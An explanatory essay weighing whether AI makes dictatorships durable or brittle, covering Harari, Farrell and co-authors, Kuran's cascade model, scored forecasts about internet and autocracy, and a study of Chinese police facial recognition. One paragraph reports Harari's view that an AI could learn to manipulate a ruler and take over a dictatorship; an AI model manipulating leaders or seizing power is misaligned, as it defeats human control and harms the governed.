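# Will AI make dictatorships durable or brittle? The disagreements that decide the question

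## The two expectations and where they part

An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Its rulers still have to find out what is happening in the country, decide what to do about it, and get other people to do it. For about a decade, some autocrats have used artificial intelligence to do parts of that work. Most of the systems they use rely on machine learning, which is statistical software that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Police can use it to match a face on a camera to a photograph on file, and censors can use it to find forbidden posts among millions.

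Analysts disagree about how AI will affect the lifespan of dictatorships. Some expect durable regimes, which have a low chance of falling in any given year. Others expect brittle ones, which look stable but can fall suddenly because their weaknesses stay hidden. Those in the second group mostly accept that AI helps the police, but they think it will also leave rulers knowing less than they believe they know, and that this will eventually hurt them.

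### The case for durability

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the case for durability in an essay for *The Atlantic*, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). He treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates both in one place. With twentieth-century technology, nobody at the center could process everything fast enough to decide well, which Harari gives as one reason the Soviet Union made far worse decisions than the United States.

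He argues that machine learning may reverse this. It can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and it works better with more information. A government that ignores privacy and puts everything about a billion people into one database will end up with much better algorithms than one that respects privacy and holds partial records on a million. If the first government also orders all its citizens to hand over their DNA and medical data, it gains an immense lead in medical research. The desire to concentrate everything at the center, once the main weakness of authoritarian states, would then become their "decisive advantage".

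Harari also expects surveillance to make control cheap. In the West Bank, he writes, Israeli security forces monitor phone calls, posts and journeys, and algorithms pick out possible threats, so that surprisingly few soldiers can control roughly 2.5 million Palestinians. He then imagines North Korea with better equipment. Every citizen wears a bracelet that records blood pressure and brain activity, and anyone whose body shows anger at a picture of Kim Jong Un could be in the gulag the next day. Finally, he suspects that people who lose their economic value to machines may lose their political power as well. The Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions, he points out, were the work of people who were vital to the economy. (The point would apply with more force to soldiers, if AI ever replaced them.)

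The efficiency argument is weakest where it assumes that more data gives a government better knowledge. This holds for DNA, since a genome stays the same whether or not a government reads it. But people may change what they say about the government when they know it is listening, and ambitious officials may distort the figures they send to the capital.

### The case for brittleness

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace criticized that step in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. Farrell later admitted in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) that irritation with Harari was one motive for the essay.

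The three start from much the same picture as Harari, but they focus on a government's ability to correct its mistakes rather than on its capacity. A government adopts a policy, sees what happens and adjusts. Machine learning is similar in that an algorithm makes a guess, receives a score and updates. In a democracy, voters, journalists and opposition parties judge the results, often badly. An autocracy scares these people out of criticizing it and relies on statistics instead. For decades Beijing promoted local officials partly on their region's economic growth, and many of them manipulated the figures, or chased quick growth and left the debt and pollution to their successors. Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which he had long advertised as a triumph of big data and AI, had similar problems. Some officials pushed villagers from their homes into city apartments to improve the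 poverty numbers, and Xi later acknowledged flaws in the campaign.

Suppose a security ministry uses machine learning to identify likely dissidents from arrest records. The records show whom the police chose to arrest, so the software flags the same groups, the police arrest more of them, and the new arrests seem to confirm the pattern in the next round of training. Critics have described this loop in democracies too, but Farrell and his co-authors think the difference is that a group harmed by a biased algorithm in a democracy can protest and has some chance of redress. In an autocracy, officials share the biases in the software, few outsiders can safely contradict them, and the leader sees his own assumptions presented as measurements. This leads to bad policy, then resentment, and eventually unrest.

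Rulers can end up in a similar bubble without software. In the formal model of *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression lowers the immediate threat to a dictator but gives him more to lose later. So he prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones, which makes serious mistakes more likely.

Farrell calls his essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and points to firmer evidence in a statistical study by Eddie Yang of censorship software that learns from self-censored posts. The durability camp also has a good reply. Officials can falsify reports and citizens can keep quiet, but everyone produces passive behavioral data without meaning to, such as records of movements, calls, payments and electricity use. Few people could fake these for years. Such records show where people go and whom they know, but they are less informative about what people would do if the police lost control of the streets,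 which is what a nervous ruler most wants to know.

Errors may also harm the state less than the brittleness camp supposes. Harari's own essay gives an example. In October 2017 a Palestinian laborer posted a picture of himself next to a bulldozer with the words "Good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software mistranslated the phrase as "Hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him, then released him when they found the mistake. The laborer suffered the harm, and the brittleness argument holds only if such mistakes add up to something that endangers the people in charge.

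### The dictator's dilemma and the protest cascade

The theory behind the brittleness camp is older than AI. As Farrell explains it, an autocrat wants to keep his enemies from organizing, so he censors and punishes. He also wants to know what people think, because diffuse anger can turn a minor incident into a national uprising. But the more he punishes dissent, the less he learns about what people think, a conflict known as the dictator's dilemma. Governments try to get around it with opinion polls that only officials may read, or with petition systems. Farrell and colleagues mention a guess, from a 2013 study, that China had been slow to delete some online complaints because the leadership found them useful.

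On the other side of the dilemma are the subjects, who adapt to punishment by pretending. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification: publicly professing support for a regime one privately opposes. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) he built a model of revolution on it. Each person in the model weighs two things, the rewards and punishments that follow from taking a side in public, and the discomfort of pretending. Let *x* be a person's private view, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition). Let *S* be the share of the public, weighted by influence, that this person expects to side openly with the opposition. The person joins the opposition when

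*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

Here *F* is the benefit of a reputation as an opponent, *f* the benefit of a reputation as a loyalist, and *N* the satisfaction of being true to oneself. As *S* grows, the left side rises and the right side falls. Everyone therefore has a tipping point, and those who dislike the regime most need the fewest companions to reach theirs. The formula leaves out hope for a better society because, Kuran reasons, one ordinary person's choice has too little effect on the outcome to influence the decision. It does include the discomfort of pretending, which Kuran raised again in an interview with the magazine Persuasion, saying that people who falsify their preferences do not like doing it.

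Whether a cascade starts can depend on a single person. In a 1978 article on collective behavior, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described each person by a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. The sociologists Macy and Evtushenko use his example of a hundred people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 protests alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all hundred are in the square. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first protester would go out and nobody would follow. Yet a pollster who got honest answers from both crowds would find them almost identical.

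Either camp can use this. A ruler with good surveillance may find it encouraging, because he doesn't need to win over a hundred people, only to find the two or three with the lowest thresholds and keep them at home. Cameras that make it riskier to stand in a small crowd also raise everyone else's threshold. But he can find the people with the lowest thresholds only if they leave some trace, and punishment teaches them to leave none. He also can't easily tell a contented population from one in which ninety people are waiting for a tenth person to show up.

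Cascades do not fully explain how regimes end. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer simulations to test Kuran's model and to explain why such cascades are possible but rare. A revolution in one country also does not always embolden people in neighboring countries. *Never out of Now* uses data from before and after the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia, and finds that the uprisings reduced criticism of the regime in some authoritarian settings.

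### A leader, a regime, or autocracy itself

"The dictatorship fell" can mean several things. A leader can lose power while the regime, meaning the group and institutions through which he ruled, survives. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and the Soviet Communist Party governed for more than a quarter of a century after that. Kuran's definition of revolution similarly excludes coups that replace one set of leaders with another without popular participation or much effect on the social order.

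A regime can also fall while autocracy survives. A clerical state replaced Iran's monarchy in 1979, and Kuran reports that some critics thought Iranians were just as oppressed as before. He gives a reason to expect this. New revolutionary rulers remember how quickly their predecessor's support crumbled, so they suppress any opposition early, even from people who risked their lives for the revolution. Farrell, discussing the brittleness argument, also concedes that a regime's fall need not bring democracy, and he gives the Arab Spring as an example. Autocracy itself ends only where it is replaced by elections that can remove the rulers.

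AI might affect the survival of a ruler, his regime and autocracy as a form of government differently. Most dictators who lose power lose it to people inside their own regime, so software that helps a president watch his generals may well protect him, but it may also wreck the institutions that would have outlived him. Harari's efficiency argument concerns autocracy's competition with democracy, whereas Farrell and his co-authors write about the blunders of particular regimes. Both could be right. Individual autocracies might collapse more often while a growing share of the world's people lived under autocracy, if another autocracy replaced each one that fell.

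### Why the two kinds look alike

In September 1977 the CIA concluded in a study of Iran that the Shah's position was very secure. Sixteen months later the monarchy had fallen. According to Kuran, Ayatollah Khomeini, who directed the revolution from exile, also expected the Shah to survive, telling close associates in the spring of 1978 that he would manage to suppress the unrest. Lenin predicted in Switzerland in early 1917 that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia. In *Now out of Never*, his 1991 paper on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, Kuran wrote that people who hid their antipathy had given governments they despised "an aura of invincibility" and had misled themselves along with everyone else.

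Even thirty years of survival is weak evidence that a regime is durable. Suppose one regime has a 1 percent chance of falling in any given year and another has a 3 percent chance. The first has about a 74 percent chance of lasting thirty years and the second about 40 percent, so the safer regime is less than twice as likely to last that long. Full stadiums and other usual signs of support add little evidence, because a regime that people secretly hate can produce them too.

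A regime could also be both durable and brittle. Durability concerns how often regimes fall, and brittleness concerns how much warning there is when they do, so a regime could be very unlikely to fall this year and still give no sign beforehand if it did. To show that AI shortens the life of dictatorships, the brittleness camp has to show that hidden weakness makes a fall more likely each year, as well as more surprising. LFC, a commenter on Farrell's post, doubted that it makes a fall more likely. Following the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, LFC attributed the Chinese regime's hold on power since 1949 to its origins in revolution and civil war, which produced a cohesive elite and fused the party with the army. On that view, the regime has never needed especially good data on what its subjects think.

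### Four cruxes

A crux is a point of disagreement such that a person who changed their mind on it would change their overall conclusion. Plenty of what the camps argue about fails this test. Take the question whether AI helps the police identify a suspect whose picture they already have. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, a recent statement of the brittleness case, grant that it does, and the concession leaves their conclusion where it was. Four questions do pass:

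1. Are the data good enough? Durability gains if a state's records reveal what people would do in spite of fear and false reporting, brittleness if they mostly return what people dare to say and officials care to report.
2. Does AI guard a ruler against insiders, that is, his own officers, ministers and security services? Durability gains if it exposes or replaces disloyal ones, brittleness if they control the system or learn to fool it.
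3. Can a closed society have the best AI? Durability gains if censorship and isolation cost it little at the frontier (the most capable models existing at a given time), brittleness if they leave it behind or dependent on open societies.
4. Does evidence from today's systems hold for transformative AI, meaning AI able to do most work now done by people, including that of soldiers, police and officials? Durability gains if greater capability removes the present weaknesses, brittleness if they come from politics and so persist.

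On the last of these, Anastasopoulos and Lian argue firmly that better AI will not rescue the autocrat. One of their reasons is arithmetic. If a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, it will catch most of the ten but also flag about ten thousand innocent people. They write that no amount of processing power can change this. That claim is too strong, because the number of false alarms depends on the system's error rate as well as on how rare dissidents are. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a hundred thousand, the same scan would produce about ten false alarms, and the police could investigate them all. The other two reasons are harder to answer. Citizens change their behavior once they learn what the system looks for, and officials and vendors have motives to distort what goes into it. A more capable AI might detect both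 the evasion and the distortion, but higher accuracy on a fixed test would not show that it could.

In 2018 Harari expected AI to obey its human masters and never rebel. In a later interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he said dictatorships were far more vulnerable than democracies to takeover by an algorithm. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, while a dictatorship has few such obstacles. If he is right, a ruler who replaces an untrustworthy general with a machine may still face a threat from inside the regime.

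The answers also depend on one another. If machines could do the work of soldiers and police, a ruler would have less reason to care what his subjects think, and the quality of his data would matter less. But he would need access to such AI. Farrell suspects that authoritarian governments already have a hidden dependence on freer societies for accurate information. If they also depend on those societies for AI models, the ruler's security would rest partly on decisions made abroad.

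## Past predictions about communication technology and dictatorship

For at least forty years, politicians and scholars have predicted how new communication technology would affect dictatorships, and enough time has passed to check several of these predictions. A prediction usually includes both an outcome, such as a regime opening up or falling, and a mechanism by which the technology will cause it. It can be right about one and wrong about the other.

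### Eight forecasts

George Shultz, then the US secretary of state, made an early prediction in *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*, a speech to Stanford alumni in Paris that the State Department printed in May 1986. He argued that technical progress depends on free access to information, so Communist governments would have to allow their people more freedom or fall further behind the West. He suspected that they had no real choice. He called China a "fascinating test" of whether a once-closed society could open. The Soviet bloc fell behind, tried to allow more freedom and collapsed by 1991. China opened its economy and put more than a billion people online, but the Communist Party still rules alone.

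In June 1989, nine days after the Chinese army cleared Tiananmen Square, Ronald Reagan told a London audience that "the Goliath of totalitarianism will be brought down by the David of the microchip". He expected technology to make it increasingly hard for states to control what people learn. He acknowledged that this might take "years or even decades", the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Tide of Democracy Sweeping Over China, East Europe, Reagan Says*. Communist governments in Eastern Europe fell within months, but the Chinese Communist Party still governs 37 years later.

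Bill Clinton's forecast is probably the best known. He made it in March 2000, while asking Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations as it prepared to join the World Trade Organization. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) predicted that as state firms shrank, the government would no longer be everyone's "employer, landlord, shopkeeper, and nanny" and would have fewer ways to control people. He also predicted that the internet would spread liberty. The number of Chinese internet addresses had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and he compared Beijing's attempt at a crackdown to nailing Jell-O to a wall.

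Clinton was right about the growth. By 2010 China had more than 380 million internet users. It also had 50,000 internet police and a quarter of a million people paid by the post to praise the government (Diamond, *Liberation Technology*, 2010). Clinton had hedged his forecast about the outcome, though not his remark about Jell-O. He said WTO membership would not create a free society overnight, and a week earlier he had told an audience in Virginia that nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years (USINFO, *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate*, 2000).

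Larry Diamond, a political scientist at Stanford, was more careful than any of the three. He wrote that digital tools help citizens expose abuses and organize protests, but also help states filter the internet and find dissenters, and that politics would decide who won. His essay still makes two forecasts. One was about Malaysia, where the ruling coalition dominated newspapers and broadcasting but left the internet fairly free. *Malaysiakini*, an online newspaper that two journalists started in 1999 with about $9,000, had become the country's most visited news site by July 2008. That March, the coalition had lost its two-thirds majority in parliament for the first time since independence. Diamond thought Malaysia was possibly closer to a democratic breakthrough than at any time in four decades. He wrote that if one came, the main causes would be an effective opposition and the government's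 blunders. In 2018, after an enormous corruption scandal, an opposition alliance defeated the coalition at the polls and took office.

Diamond's other forecast was about Iran, where the government had crushed protests over the 2009 presidential election. He wrote that the internet was creating the knowledge and the capacity to mobilize that "will eventually bring down autocracy in Iran". He gave no date, so no event can prove the forecast wrong. The Islamic Republic was still in power when the uprising of 2026 began.

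During the Arab Spring, Wael Ghonim, a Google marketing manager whose Facebook page had helped to start the Egyptian protests, said, "If you want to free a society give them Internet access". The interview was published on 10 February 2011 (Weintraub, *Google Executive calls Egypt Revolution 2.0*), and President Hosni Mubarak resigned the next day. In 2013 the army overthrew his elected successor. Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the general who led the coup, is now president, with a term that runs to 2030. Ghonim withdrew his claim five years after making it, in *Remaking Social Media for the Next Revolution* (MIT Technology Review). He explained that Mubarak had largely ignored the internet, whereas the new regime filled it with propaganda and terrorized its online critics.

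Ghonim may have made an earlier correct forecast. In a 2012 interview hosted by A World That Just Might Work (2026), he recalled writing in April 2010 that the internet would change Egyptian politics and that the 2011 election would not be like the one Mubarak had won easily in 2005. But he said this after Mubarak had fallen, and people tend to remember their correct forecasts, so the forecast is not among the eight.

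The best-known skeptic was Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian writer who had spent three years training bloggers across the former Soviet Union. In a talk on 25 January 2011 about his book of the same name, transcribed as Morozov and Myers (2011), *The Net Delusion*, he disputed Shultz's claim that governments must either censor the internet and lose growth or open it and lose control. He called this choice the dictator's dilemma, though the term usually means something else. He argued that a government can avoid the choice by blocking different things for different people. It can let investment bankers read whatever they like and restrict human rights activists to a few approved sites, using what people reveal on social networks to identify who is who. He also warned that a failed protest leaves the government with much better records for a crackdown. In 2009 Iranian state news sites had published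 photographs of protesters, circled the unidentified faces in red and asked readers for names.

In a talk, Morozov doubted that online anger would turn into crowds. He named Egypt as one of several countries where the new online movements had no connection to the older opposition. That same day, tens of thousands of Egyptians marched in the first protests of the revolution. Mubarak resigned seventeen days later, but the missing connection mattered after that. Ghonim said in an interview that the biggest question Egyptian activists kept asking was how to organize their next movement.

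The eighth forecast is a group of predictions about control in *Whither Internet Control?* (Morozov, April 2011). Morozov thought Russia and China might treat search engines and social networks as strategic industries and shut out foreign companies. Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram in March 2022. He also predicted that face recognition would identify people from photographs of protests. This has happened, but the main users have been police forces, whereas he expected freelance zealots to do most of the work in Iran. His idea of censorship tailored to the individual has been the least accurate. China's firewall and Russia's blocks mostly apply to everyone, bankers and activists alike. Chinese companies can lease approved lines to reach foreign sites, but that access depends on where people work, not on what they read or whom they know.

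### What studies of exposure measured

A regime can fall or survive for many reasons, so whether it survives is poor evidence of how communication technology affects it. A few researchers have tried to measure a mechanism directly by finding people who got access to outside information for reasons unrelated to their politics.

Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, examined the belief that Western broadcasts undermined communism. East Germans who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch West German television, so a simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers could mislead. But hills and distance kept the signal out of some areas, above all the district around Dresden, whatever the people there wanted to see. Kern and Hainmueller used this difference in reception to isolate the effect of viewing. Their data came from a survey that the East German government had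 kept secret. Between November 1988 and February 1989, a state youth institute questioned 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, who filled in unmarked forms and put them in a sealed urn.

Watching West German television made people more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its government. Viewers used it mainly for entertainment, and Kern and Hainmueller think it made the shortages, queues and propaganda easier to bear. Regional patterns in applications to leave the country supported this result. Fear of speaking openly could have distorted the result only if viewers hid their opinions more or less than people without reception did.

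East Germany's dictatorship fell, as Reagan predicted, but the closest measurement of his mechanism there counts against it. The study covers young people in a quiet winter, and it cannot show what effect Western television had the following autumn, when it broadcast pictures of East German protests. The additional support for the government did not save it, since the Berlin Wall fell within a year of the survey. A medium's effect on everyday opinion may differ from its effect in a crisis.

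For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Chen and Yang ran a randomized experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing from 2015 to 2017. They gave some of the students, chosen at random, free software for evading censorship for 18 months and tracked which foreign sites they visited. The article's subtitle, *1984 or Brave New World?*, refers to novels by George Orwell and Aldous Huxley. Orwell's dictatorship keeps information from people who might want it, while in Huxley's, people are too comfortable to want it.

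Free access alone did not lead students to look for politically sensitive news. For four months some of them were also encouraged to read blocked Western outlets, including with payments of $2.50 for quizzes that required visiting the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. After the payments stopped, these students still spent 3.4 more minutes a week on leading foreign news sites than students who had only the software, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship. By the end, 23 percent of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep their access.

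The reading made the students more pessimistic about China's economy, more skeptical of the government and more likely to plan to leave. On a scale combining all the outcomes, the median student moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile. But the students passed on little of what they learned. Chen and Yang put both results into a simple model and concluded that the censorship system might survive even if a large number of citizens got uncensored access. The result counts against Clinton's assumption that cheaper access would be enough. It would also worry a censor, because it suggests that demand is low partly out of habit and that a small push can raise it. It is unclear whether the result holds beyond university students in the capital, and planning to leave a country is very different from protesting in it.

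Foreign news can also help a regime. In a survey experiment with 1,200 Chinese internet users, *Information from Abroad* found that people with a low opinion of the regime tended to choose articles that praised other countries or criticized China. But reading fairly positive articles about foreign countries could improve their opinion of China.

The broadest evidence concerns mobile internet. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), combined opinion surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries, taken between 2008 and 2017, with maps of the spread of 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for ordinary web use. On average, people trusted their government less once 3G reached their region. The effect appeared only where the government did not censor the internet, and it was stronger where the government censored newspapers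 and television. Malaysia before 2018 met both conditions, while China, with its firewall, did not. Networks do not spread at random, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the Beijing experiment.

### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Outcome by 2026 | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Shultz, 1986: closed societies must open up or fall behind | Right about the Soviet bloc, wrong about China | Partly right: China needed an open economy but managed without open politics |
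| Reagan, 1989: the microchip defeats totalitarianism | Right about Eastern Europe, wrong so far about China | Doubtful, on the East German evidence |
| Clinton, 2000: the internet spreads liberty in China | Wrong so far | Wrong: censorship worked, and access alone changed little |
| Diamond, 2010: Malaysia is near a breakthrough | Right, in 2018 | Right: online news helped, and politics mattered more |
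| Diamond, 2010: the internet will help end autocracy in Iran | Open, with no date to test it | Right about protest, unproven about overthrow |
| Ghonim, 2011: internet access frees a society | Wrong: Mubarak fell, then the army returned | Right about starting a revolt, wrong about what followed |
| Morozov, January 2011: online movements will struggle to fill the streets | Wrong about Egypt at once | Partly right: weak organization hurt the movement later |
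| Morozov, April 2011: control will become smarter | Mostly right | Right about data and faces, wrong about tailored blocking |

Reagan, Clinton and Ghonim made much the same mistake. They looked at what the first users did with a new tool and expected the rest of the population to do the same without the government adapting. Clinton reasoned from how much the internet had changed America. Even Diamond's list of successful mobilizations starts with the "smart mobs" that gathered by text message in Manila in 2001 and forced out an elected president. Morozov made the opposite mistake about Egypt. He generalized from Iran, China and Belarus, whose governments had already learned to use the internet against their opponents, but Mubarak's had not.

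The police are the first users of AI surveillance, so a forecaster who repeated the old mistake of assuming that citizens and officials will behave as they did before would overestimate how durable dictatorships are. Harari's imaginary North Korean bracelet, which reads anger from the body, relies on the same kind of assumption. He may still be right about the bracelet, because people find it harder to control their pulse than to keep quiet online.

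Eight forecasts are a small sample, and they are not independent, because six men made them and several concern China. One country's survival is also weak evidence about whether a technology endangers dictatorships. Suppose the Chinese regime's chance of falling in any year was 1 percent without the internet, and the internet doubled it. The regime would then have had about a 59 percent chance of lasting from 2000 to 2026, against 77 percent otherwise. Clinton could therefore have been right that the internet endangered the party, even though the party survived. It would take dozens of similar regimes to tell the two cases apart. *From Evidence to Model* (Meier 2011) quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's view that separating out technology's part in such struggles is "exceedingly difficult".

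Hindsight also biases the sample. People remember the Jell-O joke because it turned out to be wrong, and they forget the hedges around it. A random sample of forecasts from the newspapers of 2000 might include many that were dull and correct. The failure rate among these eight forecasts is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often forecasts about AI will fail. The studies of television and the internet avoid this problem because the researchers did not choose cases on the basis that a forecast had failed.

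The objection that these technologies are poor comparisons for AI is harder to answer. Radio, television and the internet carry messages between people, while face recognition systems and censorship models classify people or messages for the state. A government that lets in the internet also helps its opponents, but it helps them much less when it buys cameras. This is a good reason not to infer from Malaysia that AI will weaken dictators, or from China that it will strengthen them.

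Morozov's forecasts are a partial exception, because some were about software that makes judgments. In 2009 the Chinese government wanted every computer to carry a program called Green Dam, which blocked web pages whose pictures contained too much pink, on the theory that they were pornographic. Morozov called it a poor implementation of an extremely powerful idea. Green Dam was a poor guide to the automated censorship that came later. Morozov expected the software to improve, but the form he predicted is still rare fifteen years later.

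## Facial recognition and protest in Chinese localities

Chinese police forces have bought a great deal of the facial recognition that Morozov foresaw, and *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether it works. The paper finds that police buy the technology after unrest, that conditions which usually bring people onto the streets have less effect after the purchases, and that the firms supplying the police go on to produce more software. This is the best quantitative evidence that AI entrenches a dictatorship.

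### Contracts, unrest and thunder

Beraja and colleagues took nearly three million government contracts, dated 2013 to 2019, from a database that China's finance ministry maintains and matched them to a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition. They found 28,023 contracts between these firms and police or other security bodies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The main analysis compares prefectures, the level of government below the province, and leaves out contracts that provincial governments or Beijing signed. It therefore misses much of the purchasing in Xinjiang, where the provincial government issued almost 40 percent of the contracts.

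The data on unrest come from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events, with their dates and places, from news articles around the world. They cover 9,267 incidents in China from 2014 to 2020. Only about one in four was a protest. The others were demands, such as calls for aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as a threatened boycott. The average prefecture had 2.4 events per quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.5, because a few prefectures had a great many events and most had hardly any.

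When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, or about 0.7 extra contracts compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs.

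This comparison could still mislead, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and a richer police force. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to find unrest that happened for reasons unrelated to a city's finances. Bad weather can keep people at home, make it harder to move police around, or cause hardship that people protest about. A statistical procedure picked the best predictors from 18 weather variables and their combinations. Weather was a strong enough predictor only when they combined it with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, presumably because good weather matters only if people already have something to protest about.

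Using only the unrest that this method predicted, they estimated a larger effect on purchases, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. But the procedure divides the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 different divisions was 0.24. That is slightly above the simple estimate, so the conclusion that unrest leads police to buy AI looks sound.

### Whether the cameras worked

It is harder to test whether the AI reduces unrest, because the police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favors unrest produces less of it where the police already have more AI. Without the terms that adjust for each prefecture and each quarter, their main estimate is

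*U* = 0.92*W* − 0.008*A* − 0.23(*W* × *A*)

Here *U* is the number of unrest events, *W* is how strongly the weather favors unrest, and *A* is the stock of AI that the police had bought by the previous quarter. All three are measured in standard deviations from the average. Where the police have an average stock of AI, a rise of one standard deviation in *W* raises unrest by 0.92. Where the stock is one standard deviation higher, the same rise in *W* raises unrest by 0.69, or 25 percent less. Counting AI and cameras together gives a reduction of more than half. Cameras without AI did not suppress unrest.

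The 25 percent reduction applies only to the response of protests to weather, not to the total number of protests. In a quarter with average weather, the formula implies that a larger stock of AI prevents about 0.15 events. The 25 percent figure is also imprecise. It is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in two of the four versions that Beraja and colleagues report and narrowly misses that threshold in the other two.

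AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no significant difference, so the result does not simply reflect well-run cities being quicker to adopt new technology. Past unrest and police hiring did not explain it either. But the police chose when to buy AI, and they may have taken other measures at the same time. If a security chief worried about protests ordered cameras, recruited informers and detained organizers in the same year, the estimated effect of the cameras would include the effects of the other two measures.

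Relying on news reports from a censored country is a more serious problem. Suppose police AI did nothing, but prefectures that bought more of it also kept 25 percent of their incidents out of the news. Recorded unrest would then respond 25 percent less to the weather, just as it does in the formula. Beraja and colleagues cite earlier research that the authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest. Their counts were also very similar to those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster. The results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably treat differently. These are good answers to the worry about general censorship, especially since the method already adjusts for permanent differences between prefectures and for national changes over time. They are weaker against the possibility that particular local officials hid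 more unrest as they bought more police AI, because the overall counts could still match closely.

Even if the drop is real, the people who stayed at home may be as angry as before. Beraja told MIT News, in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, that the result suggests the technology is "effective in chilling unrest". The methods he and his colleagues describe, such as tracking suspicious people and picking out new faces at a protest, would work mainly by frightening people, which leads to more preference falsification. Some people may also have taken their complaints to another prefecture or expressed them in ways that never reach the news. Unrest that depends on the weather is probably marginal, since someone who skips a protest because of thunder may not be the kind of person who would join a dangerous one in a national crisis.

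### What the contracts did for the firms

Beraja and colleagues also studied firms that won their first security contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter, counting the software products each firm registered with the government. Two years after the contract, these firms had produced about ten more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before the contract.

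Any government contract might help a firm, so they compared security contractors with firms whose first contracts came from non-security agencies in equally restive places. The security contractors still produced about ten more products. When they adjusted for firm size and contract value, the gap shrank to four and was no longer statistically significant, though it remained significant when they used the weather to predict unrest. They consider the adjustment too strict, since money is one of the ways a contract helps. Security contractors were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large difference given that only about 1 percent of such firms had ever exported. They found no sign that firms without contracts lost out.

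This finding bears on whether closed societies can have the best AI. A police force can give a firm huge numbers of face images, which few private customers can, and the firm can use what it learns to build products for shops. Repression would then support some of the research that makes it more effective. But Beraja and colleagues count products without judging their quality, and they acknowledge that most are small inventions. They also could not tell whether facial recognition drew talent away from other kinds of AI. The advantage may not extend to language models, which learn from text that censors have already shaped.

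Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases improve the AI. Their own estimates suggest that part of this cycle limits itself. If police buy AI because of unrest, and AI reduces unrest, they have one less reason to buy more.

### From fewer protests to longer survival

Beraja and colleagues measured protests at the prefecture level and do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. The two camps disagree about whether fewer local protests make the regime in Beijing any safer.

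*The Digital Dictators: How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), by the political scientists Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, argues that digital tools help dictatorships survive. Coups ousted about a third of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only about 9 percent of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. Protest has become a bigger danger. It brought down 10 of the 44 dictatorships that fell between 2000 and 2017, and another 19 lost power through elections, many of which followed mass protests. The article reports that dictatorships using digital repression, such as online censorship and surveillance, face fewer protests. Of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed, and the survivors had used significantly more digital repression on average. The typical dictatorship lasted about ten years before 2000 and nearly 25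 since.

The last comparison is weak evidence about the effect of technology. If coups became rarer for other reasons, such as the end of the Cold War, dictatorships would have lasted longer even without new technology.

The same three researchers, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, published their statistics the next month in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), which is much more cautious. They measured digital repression with expert ratings of how far governments censor, monitor or shut down social media, filter or shut down the internet, and set up social networks under state control. The ratings don't cover facial recognition, and the data end in 2017, so the paper is only indirect evidence about AI.

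When a regime raised its score by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of facing a protest in a given year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points from an average of 58 percent. Regimes that raised their scores also went on to use more torture and killing. Dictatorships with a score one point higher than others were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, against an average risk of 3.7 percent. Over ten years, that difference would raise a regime's chance of survival from about 69 to 78 percent. But the result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. In comparisons of the same regime over time, the effect on collapse was close to zero.

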